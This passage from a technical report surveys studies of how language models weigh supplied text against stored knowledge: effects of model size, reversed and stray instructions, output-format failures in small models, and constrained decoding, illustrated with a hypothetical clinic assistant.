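| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | −0.383 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | −0.445 |

The coefficients describe the setting in which the model had already answered. If p is the probability that the model adopts the false statement instead of keeping its own answer, then

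log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β log(views + 1)

A coefficient of −0.376 means that the odds of adopting the statement fall by 31% each time page views rise by a factor of about 2.7. At −0.503 they fall by 40%.

When given only the statement, four of the five models accepted it almost regardless of popularity. Llama was the exception, partly because some statements were impossible, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Excluding all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted weakened the effect of popularity in the other setting but did not remove it. Gemini has the largest coefficient, but its follow rate barely differed between the two groups, and the effect loses statistical significance if answers that match neither source count as a separate outcome.

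Some of the popularity effect may come from questions the models couldn't answer from memory. Without any text, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of questions correctly, and the main analysis doesn't adjust for this. None of the five is a small language model, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a small one would do.

The contrast between the settings still matters for hybrid systems, because many of them feed the model's earlier output back into the prompt. The tutoring agent, for example, wrote in its working memory that cellulose is indigestible before it had retrieved that fact. If the knowledge base had contained a different claim, the prompt would have included both that claim and the agent's own earlier answer. A builder should therefore run the altered-item test on the whole system, since testing a single question and rule may give too favourable a result.

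### What the task requires

Jeripity Venkata also varied the instructions on 100 of the questions. All five models followed the false statement essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed it between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek V3) of the time. A firm instruction to use only the document therefore seems to eliminate override, at least in large models.

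Sun and colleagues found otherwise by keeping the facts fixed and changing what the model had to do with them. When the task was to copy out the sentence that answered a question, conflict with stored knowledge made little difference. When the model had to answer from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with an implausible contradictory passage than with one that agreed with its stored knowledge.

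Conflict lowered scores even more when the task called for the model's own knowledge and the passage was a distraction. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one and 71.8% with an implausible one. A passage that helps in one task can therefore hurt performance in another, and whether a given memorization ratio is good or bad depends on which source the model should use. Reversed instructions, like those of Farajidizaji and Raina, test the same kind of conflict with behaviour instead of facts, and the rate at which models fail to follow them corresponds to memory recall.

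The two studies probably disagree about the instruction "use only the document" because their documents differ. Jeripity Venkata's document was a single sentence that stated the answer in nearly the words of the question, so the task was close to copying. Sun and colleagues used passages that often needed some paraphrase or inference, which gives stored knowledge more chance to interfere. A clinic whose rules contain exceptions and cross-references should test its assistant on rules of that kind, because a rule like "Bladder infection: six days" is too easy.

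### Supplying irrelevant text

The last test supplies text that is irrelevant to the question, as retrieval systems sometimes do by mistake. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use supplied text, scores each answer as 1 or 0. With relevant text, whether true or false, the model scores 1 if it gives the answer in the text. With irrelevant text, it scores 1 if it gives the same answer as it did without any text.

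That second rule suits a general assistant. Under it, the models that named Paris as the capital of France after reading about Canada behaved correctly. The same behaviour is a fault in a system that should answer only from its knowledge base. If the clinic has no rule on a subject, its assistant should reply that it found none. The clinic should count those replies separately from textbook answers and from numbers taken from the wrong rule.

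The choice of irrelevant text affects how hard the test is. For one of their datasets, Hagström and colleagues picked unrelated facts at random. For another, they took the paragraph that looked most relevant to the question from the same Wikipedia page, leaving out the one that held the answer. When similarity search returns the wrong text, it tends to be text of this second kind. Many of the methods they compared also looked better on simple artificial data than on realistic data. To test the bladder infection question, the clinic should supply its rule for kidney infections, which also names an antibiotic and a number of days.

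## Choosing a model size

Experiments since 2021 disagree about whether larger models rely more on stored knowledge. If they do, the best choice for a builder who wants answers to come from the knowledge base is the smallest model that can keep to the format. In some experiments, larger models stuck to their stored answers more than smaller ones did, while in others only the larger models could override their priors. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the prompt contradicted, which could be a fact, the meaning of a label or the usual goal of a task.

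### Contradicted facts

The early evidence for the claim comes from Longpre and colleagues, who built the altered passages about Taiwan and the gates of heaven. They fine-tuned Google's T5 models at four sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, to answer questions from a passage. On questions close to the training data, the memorization ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew, with no sign of levelling off. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the ratio was far lower, but it also rose for the largest model.

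However, these models had learned to ignore passages during training. A search system supplied one passage for each training question, and the model had to give the right answer whether or not the passage contained it. When the passage lacked the answer, the model could only reduce its error by memorizing the answer, and a larger model can presumably memorize more answers. The memorization ratio rose when Longpre and colleagues trained models on worse search results, and fell almost to zero when they used passages that always contained the answer. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* likewise found little memorization in models trained with a good search system.

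A fairer comparison of sizes uses only questions that every model can answer, because larger models otherwise know more of the answers. In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) tested two T5 models and three PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They kept only the questions that all five models answered correctly without any text, then supplied a passage with a false but plausible answer. The larger models followed the passage less often, both straight after pretraining and after ordinary fine-tuning, so knowing more answers does not fully explain the effect.

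Training data again made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the fine-tuned models gave the altered answer as Li and colleagues removed more of the training examples whose passage didn't support the required answer. None of these versions was trained on altered passages.

| Fine-tuning data | PaLM, 62 billion | T5, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer required even with an irrelevant passage | 15% | 37% |
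| Passage counts as relevant if it contains the answer's words | 20% | 51% |
| Stricter check that the passage supports the answer | 33% | 54% |
| Noisiest dataset left out altogether | 52% | 69% |

PaLM, the larger model, trailed T5 in every row, though the two also differ in design. Cleaner fine-tuning data improved PaLM by 37 points and T5 by 32, more than the gap between the models, so a builder in 2022 would have done better to clean the data than to switch to a smaller model. The comparison is little help to someone choosing between 1 and 3 billion parameters because it starts at 3 billion. Smaller T5 models responded too poorly to example prompts for the team to measure what they knew.

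More recent models, tuned to follow instructions, show a similar pattern when the contradiction is a bare assertion. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, compared a smaller and a larger model from each of four families (Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. They added a false hint to each question, such as "the correct answer is A", and measured the relative loss of accuracy:

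relative accuracy drop = (original accuracy − accuracy with the hint) / original accuracy

Drops are measured relative to the starting score, so a fall from 80% to 75% is a drop of 6.25%, and a fall from 60% to 55% is a drop of 8.33%. In every family, the larger model had the smaller drop. The larger models weren't ignoring hints in general, because all the models scored nearly 100% when the hint was true.

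Samsami and colleagues call this resilience, and it is desirable in a general assistant. In the clinic's assistant, the same behaviour would be override if the "hint" were rule 12. The comparison is imperfect because their prompt didn't include an instruction to trust the hint, whereas a rule comes with an instruction to use it. Large models also don't always resist false statements, as Jeripity Venkata's results showed.

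### Labels with a new meaning

Another kind of experiment changes the meaning of the answer labels rather than the facts. The researcher puts worked examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, but swaps the labels so that every glowing review is labelled "negative". The model then labels new reviews, and the researcher scores its answers against the ordinary labels. A model that has picked up the swap therefore scores below 50%. If it would normally get 80% right, it should fall to 20%.

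*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reports this test on several model families, with 16 examples of each label. Small models answered much as before. The average score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the swapped labels. Even the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. These results contradict the simple form of the claim, since the larger models presumably had stronger priors and still followed the swapped labels more.

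PaLM scored as low as 31% with every label swapped, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never scored below chance at any size. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", the tuned models did better than the untuned ones, with a 9.6% improvement at 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning had apparently made the models quicker to learn a new labelling but more reliant on the ordinary meaning of familiar labels. If a clinic uses "urgent" to mean "within two weeks", a neutral code such as "U2" may therefore be safer than the word.

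None of those models is recent. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how five of them scored on short film reviews. Answers are again scored against the ordinary labels, so a lower score in the last three columns means the model followed the swap more often.

| Model | 8 ordinary examples | 1 swapped example | 4 swapped | 8 swapped |
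|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, tuned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion, tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion, tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 73.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, untuned | 91.9 | 78.5 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 68.6 | 47.4 |

The results don't consistently rise or fall with model size. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model adopted the swap less often than both the smaller and the larger Gemma models. The untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model adopted it in about 63% of cases with eight examples, and the tuned version did so less often, as with PaLM. All five scores were still falling at eight examples, so more examples might have led more of the models to adopt the swap.

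Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't override label meanings, and reports an override rate of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do. The prompt also kept its opening instruction to classify the review's sentiment, so a model that ignored the examples was arguably doing what it was told.

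### Reversed instructions

The fullest recent evidence on small models comes from a July 2026 study by Farajidizaji and Raina, which removes that ambiguity by stating the unusual request outright. They tested five instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models share a design and a training recipe, so they differ mainly in size. Each model received the same items twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with the reversed one (choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer). The study used three wordings of each instruction and three datasets for each task.

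Their main measure is the instruction-following failure rate, or IFFR. Let y be the correct answer, ŷˢ the model's answer under the standard instruction and ŷⁿˢ its answer under the non-standard, reversed one. Then

IFFR = P(ŷⁿˢ = y | ŷˢ = y)

The IFFR is how often a model still gives the ordinary correct answer after being told not to, counting only items it normally gets right. Other items are excluded because a model that can't do the task will often choose a wrong option by accident and so appear to follow the instruction. The table gives the IFFR in percent, averaged over the three wordings, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

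| Dataset | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multiple choice* | | | | | |
| RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.72 (70) | 97.97 (81) | 80.74 (91) | 25.09 (93) | 4.15 (95) |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.75 (65) | 92.06 (80) | 36.06 (92) | 20.06 (95) | 0.53 (98) |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 70.63 (57) | 83.64 (73) | 30.80 (86) | 15.73 (92) | 1.38 (97) |
| *Sentiment* | | | | | |
| Social media posts | 95.71 (88) | 89.80 (90) | 29.45 (90) | 20.04 (89) | 2.74 (90) |
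| Film reviews | 93.57 (82) | 84.14 (85) | 36.83 (89) | 49.92 (90) | 8.63 (92) |
| Financial news | 97.67 (93) | 94.06 (97) | 32.54 (95) | 57.29 (94) | 2.38 (99) |
| *Arithmetic word problems* | | | | | |
| MAWPS | 60.83 (27) | 24.21 (40) | 25.23 (71) | 4.19 (81) | 5.61 (94) |
| Calc-asdiv-a | 60.14 (35) | 24.18 (55) | 29.73 (89) | 6.31 (80) | 1.41 (97) |
| MultiArith | 60.69 (9) | 21.51 (6) | 19.91 (48) | 5.19 (78) | 17.73 (97) |

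Of 1,000 science questions like those in ARC-Challenge, the 2-billion-parameter model normally gets about 803 right. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chooses the right one on about 739 of those 803 and changes its answer on only 64. The 27-billion-parameter model normally gets about 975 right. Given the same instruction, it repeats the right answer on about 5 of those and changes it on the other 970. The larger model has more scientific knowledge and is also far better at following an instruction to answer incorrectly.

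The IFFR that guessing would produce depends on the task. A model that picked at random because the reversed instruction confused it would have an IFFR of 25% on four-option questions and 50% on sentiment. The 4-billion-parameter model's 31% and 36% on the science sets are far lower than the 2-billion-parameter model's rates, but they are no better than random choice. In arithmetic, guessing would produce an IFFR near zero, and a low rate may not mean success, because IFFR counts only the ordinary answer as a failure. If the ordinary answer is 12 and the model should return 24, a response of 17 is wrong but isn't counted. The 2-billion-parameter model's 24% on two of the arithmetic sets therefore doesn't show that it can double a number on request.

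On all three multiple-choice sets, the failure rate rises between 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, then falls at larger sizes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) offers a possible explanation for curves of this shape. A task may contain or resemble an easier one, which the paper calls a distractor task. The smallest models can do neither task and answer roughly at random. Somewhat larger models learn the easier task and do that instead. Even larger models may learn the real task, and performance recovers. Here the easier task would be finding the correct option, and the real task would be finding it and then choosing a different one. A builder who moves from 0.8 to 2 billion parameters could therefore get a model that is better at answering science questions but worse at following instructions.

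Some of the exceptions are more reliable than others. MultiArith has only 180 problems, and the two smallest models normally solve about 16 and 11 of them, so their rates there are unreliable. The rise to 17.73% at 27 billion parameters is based on about 175 solved problems, so it isn't a small-sample fluke. Farajidizaji and Raina don't explain the rise.

At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the wording of the instruction often mattered as much as the size of the model. Across the three wordings, the standard deviation of the rate was 28 points for the 4-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge and 47 points for the 9-billion-parameter model on financial news. A spread of 47 points is possible only if the model nearly always ignored at least one wording and largely obeyed another, so its average of 57% does not describe how it responds to any particular wording. The apparent decline from 4 to 9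 billion parameters on film reviews and financial news is well within this spread. It also coincides with a change of set-up, since the team ran the smaller models itself on those tasks and used a hosted service for the two largest.

Farajidizaji and Raina also switched off Qwen's thinking mode, so the models couldn't write out their reasoning before answering. For multiple choice and sentiment, they looked only at the scores of the permitted first tokens, such as A, B, C and D. The model had to find the right answer and reject it in one pass, and a small model might do better if it could first write "the answer is B, so I'll choose C". The restriction is realistic for some hybrid systems, though, such as the tutoring agent, where software chose between actions in much the same way.

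All five models come from one family, so the sizes at which behaviour changes may not carry over to other families, though the direction probably does. In Samsami and colleagues' experiments, the larger models were harder to mislead with a false hint. When told to answer with a wrong option, the larger model also complied better in three of the four families, with Gemma as the exception.

### Thinking before answering

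A bigger model without thinking can still fail badly at requests like these. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 instructions, half in English and half in Chinese, that go against habits models acquire in training. Examples include writing code without comments and giving ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks. In one category, the model must get a set number of easy questions wrong, such as exactly five out of ten. Language models marked the answers, and their marks matched those of human experts 98% of the time after the researchers tuned the marking prompts.

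The strongest models of 2025 did fairly well overall, with OpenAI's o3 scoring highest at 76% in English. The Qwen3 family shows how much scores depended on size. The two models below are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters, and the other uses about 22 billion of 235 billion. The figures are percentages for the English instructions.

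| Model | All instructions | Deliberately wrong answers | Counterfactual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, no thinking | 30.43 | 14.34 | 45.68 |
| Qwen3 235B, no thinking | 40.28 | 21.86 | 51.85 |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 49.21 | 57.35 | 72.22 |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 54.22 | 58.42 | 68.52 |

On deliberately wrong answers, using eight times as many parameters raised the score by 7.5 points without thinking and about one point with it, while thinking raised the smaller model's score by 43 points. In Chinese, thinking raised the smaller model's score from 6% to 93%. The thinking and non-thinking models are separately tuned versions, so some of the gain may come from the tuning. But DeepSeek-V3.1, which is far larger than either, scored 0% on the same category in English, so its failure clearly wasn't due to a lack of size.

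The non-thinking 30-billion-parameter model scored 14%, while Qwen3.5 at 27 billion obeyed almost perfectly, but the models belong to different generations and their tasks differed. Getting exactly five of ten questions wrong requires planning and counting, which picking any wrong option doesn't. *Inverse IFEval* tested no models that count as small in this report, so its results give builders a reason to try thinking but don't show how much it would help at 2 or 4 billion parameters.

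### Instructions that the model should ignore

Greater responsiveness to instructions is a drawback when the prompt contains instructions that are not meant for the model. Documents often contain such instructions. For example, a rule copied from the clinic's shared drive might end with "(please shorten this)" or "send as a table", which an editor left there months ago.

*The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of such cases called DistractionIF. Each item has one real instruction, such as to translate or summarise a text, and a text containing three stray requests in the form of comments, notes or remnants of a web page. The model passes only if it does the real task, keeps the format and ignores all three requests. With thinking turned off, the Qwen3 models' average pass rate fell from 66% at 0.6 billion parameters to 38% at 235 billion. It fell whether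 the real instruction came in the same message as the text, in a later message or in a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the builder sets.

Thinking helped a lot with deliberately wrong answers, but here it worsened the results of the dense Qwen3 models, which have up to about 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. It improved the results of the mixture-of-experts models. Su and colleagues point out that they can't separate the effect of design from that of size, because they had no dense models as large as the mixture-of-experts ones.

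To explain the decline, they measured how natural each model found a good and a bad response to the same prompt. Perplexity is the usual measure. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | everything before it))

and a low value means that the model expected the text. They divided the perplexity of a response that obeyed the stray requests by that of one that ignored them. The ratio was 2.24 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.45 at 8 billion and 1.30 at 32 billion. Larger models, on this reading, see less difference between being distracted and doing the job.

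The measurement is confounded because the bad responses all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the good ones from Google's Gemini. A larger Qwen3 model may assign the bad responses higher probability because their style resembles its own output, regardless of content. This confound doesn't affect the pass rates, so they are stronger evidence.

Model size alone doesn't determine the decline, either. After Su and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, rewarding it for each criterion it met, its pass rate with a system prompt rose from 60% to 75.5%. Its score on a standard test of instruction-following barely changed.

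This failure differs from bypass and override because the model pays too much attention to the supplied text and treats part of it as a command. It is a particular risk for knowledge bases that contain instructions on purpose. The tutoring agent's policy cues were advice the model was supposed to act on, and a clinical guideline may well include "repeat the test in three days". A simple filter for commands would not separate such instructions from an editor's note.

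### Why size helps in some conflicts and not in others

To follow an unusual instruction, a model needs a prior that it can override and the skill to understand and apply the instruction. In the sentiment experiments, the prior hardly changes with size, since the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model already recognises 88% of positive and negative posts. A larger model therefore has little more to suppress and is much more skilled at suppressing it, so size looks like an advantage in these experiments.

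Larger models have stronger priors about facts, because they have seen the capital of France, or the usual treatment for a bladder infection, more often in training and stored it more reliably. If the prompt doesn't specify which source to prefer, it is reasonable for a larger model to favor what it learned over a passage that disagrees, and fine-tuning in the T5 and PaLM experiments had even rewarded this. Larger size then looks like a disadvantage. In DistractionIF, skill at detecting requests becomes the problem, because a model that detects them readily also detects the wrong ones.

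A model's generation matters as much as the kind of conflict. In 2023, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on swapped labels, while a later 8-billion-parameter Llama model adopted the swap more often than not on film reviews, with fewer examples. The test sets differ, but training evidently mattered more than a twentyfold difference in size. Results for T5 and PaLM show that larger models can rely more on their priors, and that flawed training data encourages this, but they don't predict how a 2026 model will behave.

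The claim that larger models lean more on their priors also runs together two quantities that a builder should keep apart. Let K be the share of questions that a model can answer from its weights, and let m be its memory recall on those questions. If every rule changed, then

share of all questions lost to override = K × m

Pandey's closed-book tests showed that K rises with model size. The experiments above are mostly about m, which can fall as size increases if the model has learned to follow instructions well.

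In another invented example, the clinic considers two models and rewrites all 100 of its rules. Without the rules, the smaller model gives the textbook answer to 20 questions. With the new rules, it still gives that answer to half of those questions, so 10 of its answers are outdated. The larger model gives the textbook answer to 60 questions without the rules and to 10% of those with them, so 6 are outdated. The larger model is safer by this measure, although it can answer three times as many questions without using the rules while they still agree with the textbook. For a simulated pupil, being able to give those 60 answers unaided is itself a defect, so the smaller model may be better even though it keeps a larger share of its textbook answers.

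### What to measure before choosing

Size alone seems to support a few inferences. A model of 2 billion parameters or fewer, answering without thinking, will probably fail when an instruction reverses a familiar task. The tutoring team's experience suggests that many models below 1 billion can't keep to a format. A recent 27-billion-parameter model will usually follow a clear instruction to reverse a task. A larger model from the same family and generation can usually answer more questions from prior knowledge, which makes bypass more likely.

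Most small language models fall between those points, where the published figures are a poor guide. The steepest change in the Qwen3.5 results came between 2 and 9 billion parameters. A builder with one consumer graphics card is likely to be choosing within that range, and a change of wording there could turn a failure into a success. A builder should therefore compare two or three candidate sizes on the system's own questions, with several wordings of the instruction, and with thinking both on and off if the model allows it. The closed-book run gives K, and the altered rules give m. Including a few rules with stray requests left in them will show whether the candidate that follows instructions more closely also follows requests it should ignore.

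The test needs enough questions to tell the candidates apart. If a model fails on a true share p of cases, the standard error of the rate measured on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The 2-billion-parameter model could solve 11 of the MultiArith problems. With a sample that small, a failure rate of about 21% has a standard error of 12 points, so the true rate could easily be 5% or 40%. If each candidate model is tested on 100 altered rules, the difference between failure rates of 10% and 20% is about twice its standard error, which is just enough to act on. Only questions that the model can answer without the rule count towards the 100, so a builder testing a very small model may have to write several hundred rules to get enough of them.

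## Getting a small model to keep to a format and procedure

Larger models break format less often, but a builder limited to one graphics card needs other ways to deal with the remaining failures. Most measurements of the problem use JSON, a text format that stores a record as named fields, such as {"rule": 12, "days": 5}. A schema lists the fields a record must contain and the type of value each can hold.

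### Four kinds of failure

The simplest failure is malformed structure. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, one of which was to turn a receipt into JSON. Two models wrote prices as text ("4.98" instead of 4.98), although the schema required numbers. A person would hardly notice the difference, but it could stop a program that adds up the prices.

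A model can also skip a step. Another of Chavan's tasks called for two actions, a web search and an email. The 0.6-billion-parameter model requested the search and left out the email.

A model sometimes answers the question but doesn't follow the instruction about how to answer. Murthy, Kumar and colleagues (2024) told models in *KCIF* to answer multiple-choice questions with the text of the correct option, but some gave its letter instead.

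The last failure is output with a valid structure but the wrong content. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to schedule a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model produced a calendar record with the right date, time, attendee and topic but a length of 180 minutes, and a calendar program would have booked the meeting because the record was correctly formatted.

### Answering and obeying at once

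*KCIF* measures how much accuracy a model loses when it must answer a question and also do something simple with the answer. Murthy and colleagues took five existing question sets and added 13 types of instruction, such as printing the answer in capitals, adding one to it if it is a number, or sorting the wrong options. They tested models from 1 to 405 billion parameters and let them reason in writing before answering. The baseline is each model's score when it only has to give the letter of the right option.

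| Model | Baseline score (%) | Average points lost | Share of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 36 | 33 | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44 | 31 | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 55 | 31 | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 81 | 30 | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 47 | 38 | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 59 | 40 | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 79 | 41 | 52.5% |

Murthy and colleagues summarise the loss as 40 to 50% in the largest models and sometimes over 80% in small ones. The loss in points barely changes with size, and the percentages differ mainly because small models start with lower scores. The percentage is still more useful to a builder. The smallest Qwen model kept roughly one in ten of its correct answers when the instruction was added, compared with nearly two in three for the largest.

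Some of these failures come from a lack of skill rather than a forgotten instruction. For example, printing text backwards is hard for a model that processes tokens instead of letters. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size probably do better.

Models of every size also typically performed 5 to 20% worse when given an instruction that didn't apply, such as "add one if the answer is a number" when the answer was a word. Clinic rules are full of conditions like this. For example, the assistant should ignore a rule requiring an extra blood test for patients over 65 when the patient is 30.

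### A format that never appeared

A model may also lack a format altogether. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) reports this in one of two Spanish-language security models, which have 662 million and 1.1 billion parameters. For some requests, each model should write a tool call, which is a special marker token followed by a JSON object that names a program to run and the values to give it.

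The two models share the same code, vocabulary and marker, but were trained on different text. About 65% of the smaller model's text was code and technical material, and only about 0.1% consisted of conversations in the required format. The larger model was trained mostly on web pages and educational prose, then in a second phase on about 6 billion tokens meant to teach tool use.

The project's benchmark gave the two models almost the same score for tool use, 0.660 and 0.650. Santillana then gave both models six real examples from their training data, with the original instructions. The smaller model wrote a well-formed call for every example, each time with a sensible command that differed from the one in the data, while the larger model wrote none. The benchmark had given credit whenever the right tool's name appeared in the output, so a model that only wrote about tools scored about as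 well as one that called them.

The larger model gave the marker a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 where a call should have begun. In the earliest surviving copy of the model, this probability averaged 43%, and the model wrote calls on three of five examples, all of them word-for-word copies of training data. The probability fell below one in a million over the next 12,000 training steps, on text that was 90% prose and 5% code.

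The 6 billion tokens of tool training didn't bring the format back, apparently because tool examples were a minority in a broad mixture. A short run of 2,202 steps, using mostly assistant replies and about a thousandth as many tokens, restored it in 3.3 hours on one graphics card. Devoting a short run to the behaviour seems to have mattered more than the variety of the data or the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. Santillana at first credited varied data and a higher rate, but in five further runs, every combination of narrow or varied data with a low or high rate restored the format.

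The repaired model passed 53.6% of 166 new requests, compared with 42.8% for the smaller model. Neither had learned when not to call a tool. When a question mentioned a software flaw or a command but asked only for an explanation, the smaller model answered without a tool call 9% of the time and the repaired model 17%.

This comparison doesn't prove that pretraining on code teaches a model the format, because the models also differ in size, amount of training and data order. However, most of those differences should have favoured the larger model, and it lost the format during the prose-heavy stretch of a single training run.

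Automatic checks can also miss correct output. Santillana's own test program once deleted all special tokens before looking for the marker, so it recorded no calls from a model that had written eight correct ones. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025) compared human marking with a program that looked for answers in a fixed layout. On 100 easy science questions, people marked 75 of a 1.7-billion-parameter model's answers correct, and the program found 8. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 93 and 3. The human figure is the better measure of what the model knows, but if a similar program reads the clinic assistant's output, the clinic will get only the answers that the program finds.

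### Why small models lose what they rarely see

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trace failures on rare tasks to competition within the model during training. They first analyse a simplified network that learns several tasks at once. Task k makes up a fraction π_k of the training data, and λ_kj measures how much the network's error on that task falls when it learns the task's feature j. The value of that feature to the whole training run is

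u_kj = π_k λ_kj

and a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N with the highest values. Suppose a format appears in 0.1% of the data and its main feature is worth 1. Its value is 0.001, the same as that of a feature worth only 0.01 in a task that makes up 10% of the data. A small network therefore fills up with minor refinements of common tasks before it reaches the format, even if it could easily learn the format on its own.

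Training makes this worse. Each rare example changes the weights, but in a small network, updates from common tasks undo the change before the next rare example appears. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are smaller and undo less of the change.

The team then pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with artificial three-token puzzles mixed in. Only the larger models learned the rarer puzzles. Models also learned less from a hundred puzzles once every hundred batches than from one puzzle in every batch, even though the total number of puzzles was the same.

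The team tested puzzles rather than output formats, and didn't test models trained for much longer than is usual for their size. The account still fits what happened to Santillana's larger model, which lost its tool calls when prose crowded them out of the training data and regained them after a short training run in which they were frequent. Size can't explain why the smaller model kept the format. Santillana attributes this to code, which is full of the brackets, quotation marks and named fields that make up a tool call, so the smaller model had already learned most of the format.

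### Where to put the format instruction

The easiest remedy is to ask for the format only after the model has answered the problem. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format such as JSON in the same prompt as the problem lowered scores by 3.9 points on average. Showing the model a schema or worked examples left most of the loss in place. Asking for an ordinary answer first, and for the formatted version in a second turn, recovered most of the lost points.

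The second turn may be riskier for a small model. When Lee and colleagues asked for essays in LaTeX, a typesetting format, with thinking switched on, the 3-billion-parameter model's quality score fell by 6.5 points when it used one turn and by 12.9 points when it used two.

Longer prompts do not necessarily work better. Srivastava and colleagues found that, on school mathematics problems, a plain question did as well as or better than prompts with worked examples or requests to reason step by step. Instructions to a fine-tuned model should also match those used in training exactly. Santillana discarded one set of results partly because the test omitted the opening instructions included in every training example.

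### Fewer actions, and how to score them

A model that has to choose from a list should do better if the list is short and each choice is a separate step. Santillana's two models opened a tool call on every request that needed one, but they picked the right tool out of five only 72% and 78% of the time. Santillana didn't vary the number of tools, so the benefit of cutting the list to two or three is unknown. One action per step would at least avoid the kind of omission in Chavan's email task, because software could ask for the second action after completing the first. The list should also include an action for doing nothing, because both of Santillana's models often called a tool when none was needed.

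With a short list, software can compare the scores of the permitted actions, as the tutoring agent's did, instead of letting the model write freely. For a set of actions A, each with its own token, the probability of action a becomes

p(a | A) = exp(z_a) / Σ_{b in A} exp(z_b)

This calculation doesn't show how likely the model was to choose any of the permitted actions. Suppose the model gives "search" a probability of 0.00002 and "answer" 0.00001. The software then reports 67% for "search", although the model gave 99.997% of the probability to other tokens. A builder should record the total probability of the permitted actions and treat a very low total as a sign that the model hasn't learned the format.

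The software also has to read the scores at the right position. Santillana's smaller model wrote a call every time, but it always put a line break before its marker. The marker's probability at the first position was therefore never above 2 in a million, and comparing scores there would have been meaningless.

### Constrained decoding step by step

Grammar-constrained decoding extends this idea from one choice to a whole record:

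1. Before the model runs, software converts the schema into a set of rules that determine what can come next at any point in the output.
2. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token as usual.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one.
4. It picks a token from those that remain, updates its place in the rules and returns to step 2 until the record is complete.

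If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, the rescaled probability is

p′(v) = p(v) / Σ_{w allowed} p(w) for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others

A completed record must fit the schema, because the software removed every token that could have broken it. The content has no such guarantee. For any two allowed tokens a and b, the denominators cancel:

p′(a) / p′(b) = p(a) / p(b)

If the clinic's assistant considered the textbook's 3 twice as likely as the rule's 5, it still does after the masking.

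The guarantee of valid structure also has practical limits. A record is invalid if it reaches the maximum output length before its closing bracket. *TruncProof* reports that only 1 to 36% of outputs from existing methods were valid under tight length limits, and introduces a method that plans for the limit. In *STAGE*, a paper on turning documents into JSON, the constraint software could process only 798 of the 851 test schemas.

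*TruncProof* (2026) used models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, so anyone building a small system should set a generous output limit and test the schema before relying on it.

### What the constraint does to answers

In models of up to 4 billion parameters, using software to enforce the format raised accuracy in some measurements and lowered it in others. The table compares accuracy under enforcement with accuracy when the format is specified only in the prompt.

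| Study | Model | Task | Requested (%) | Enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavan | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 14 mixed tasks | 87.1 | 94.3 |
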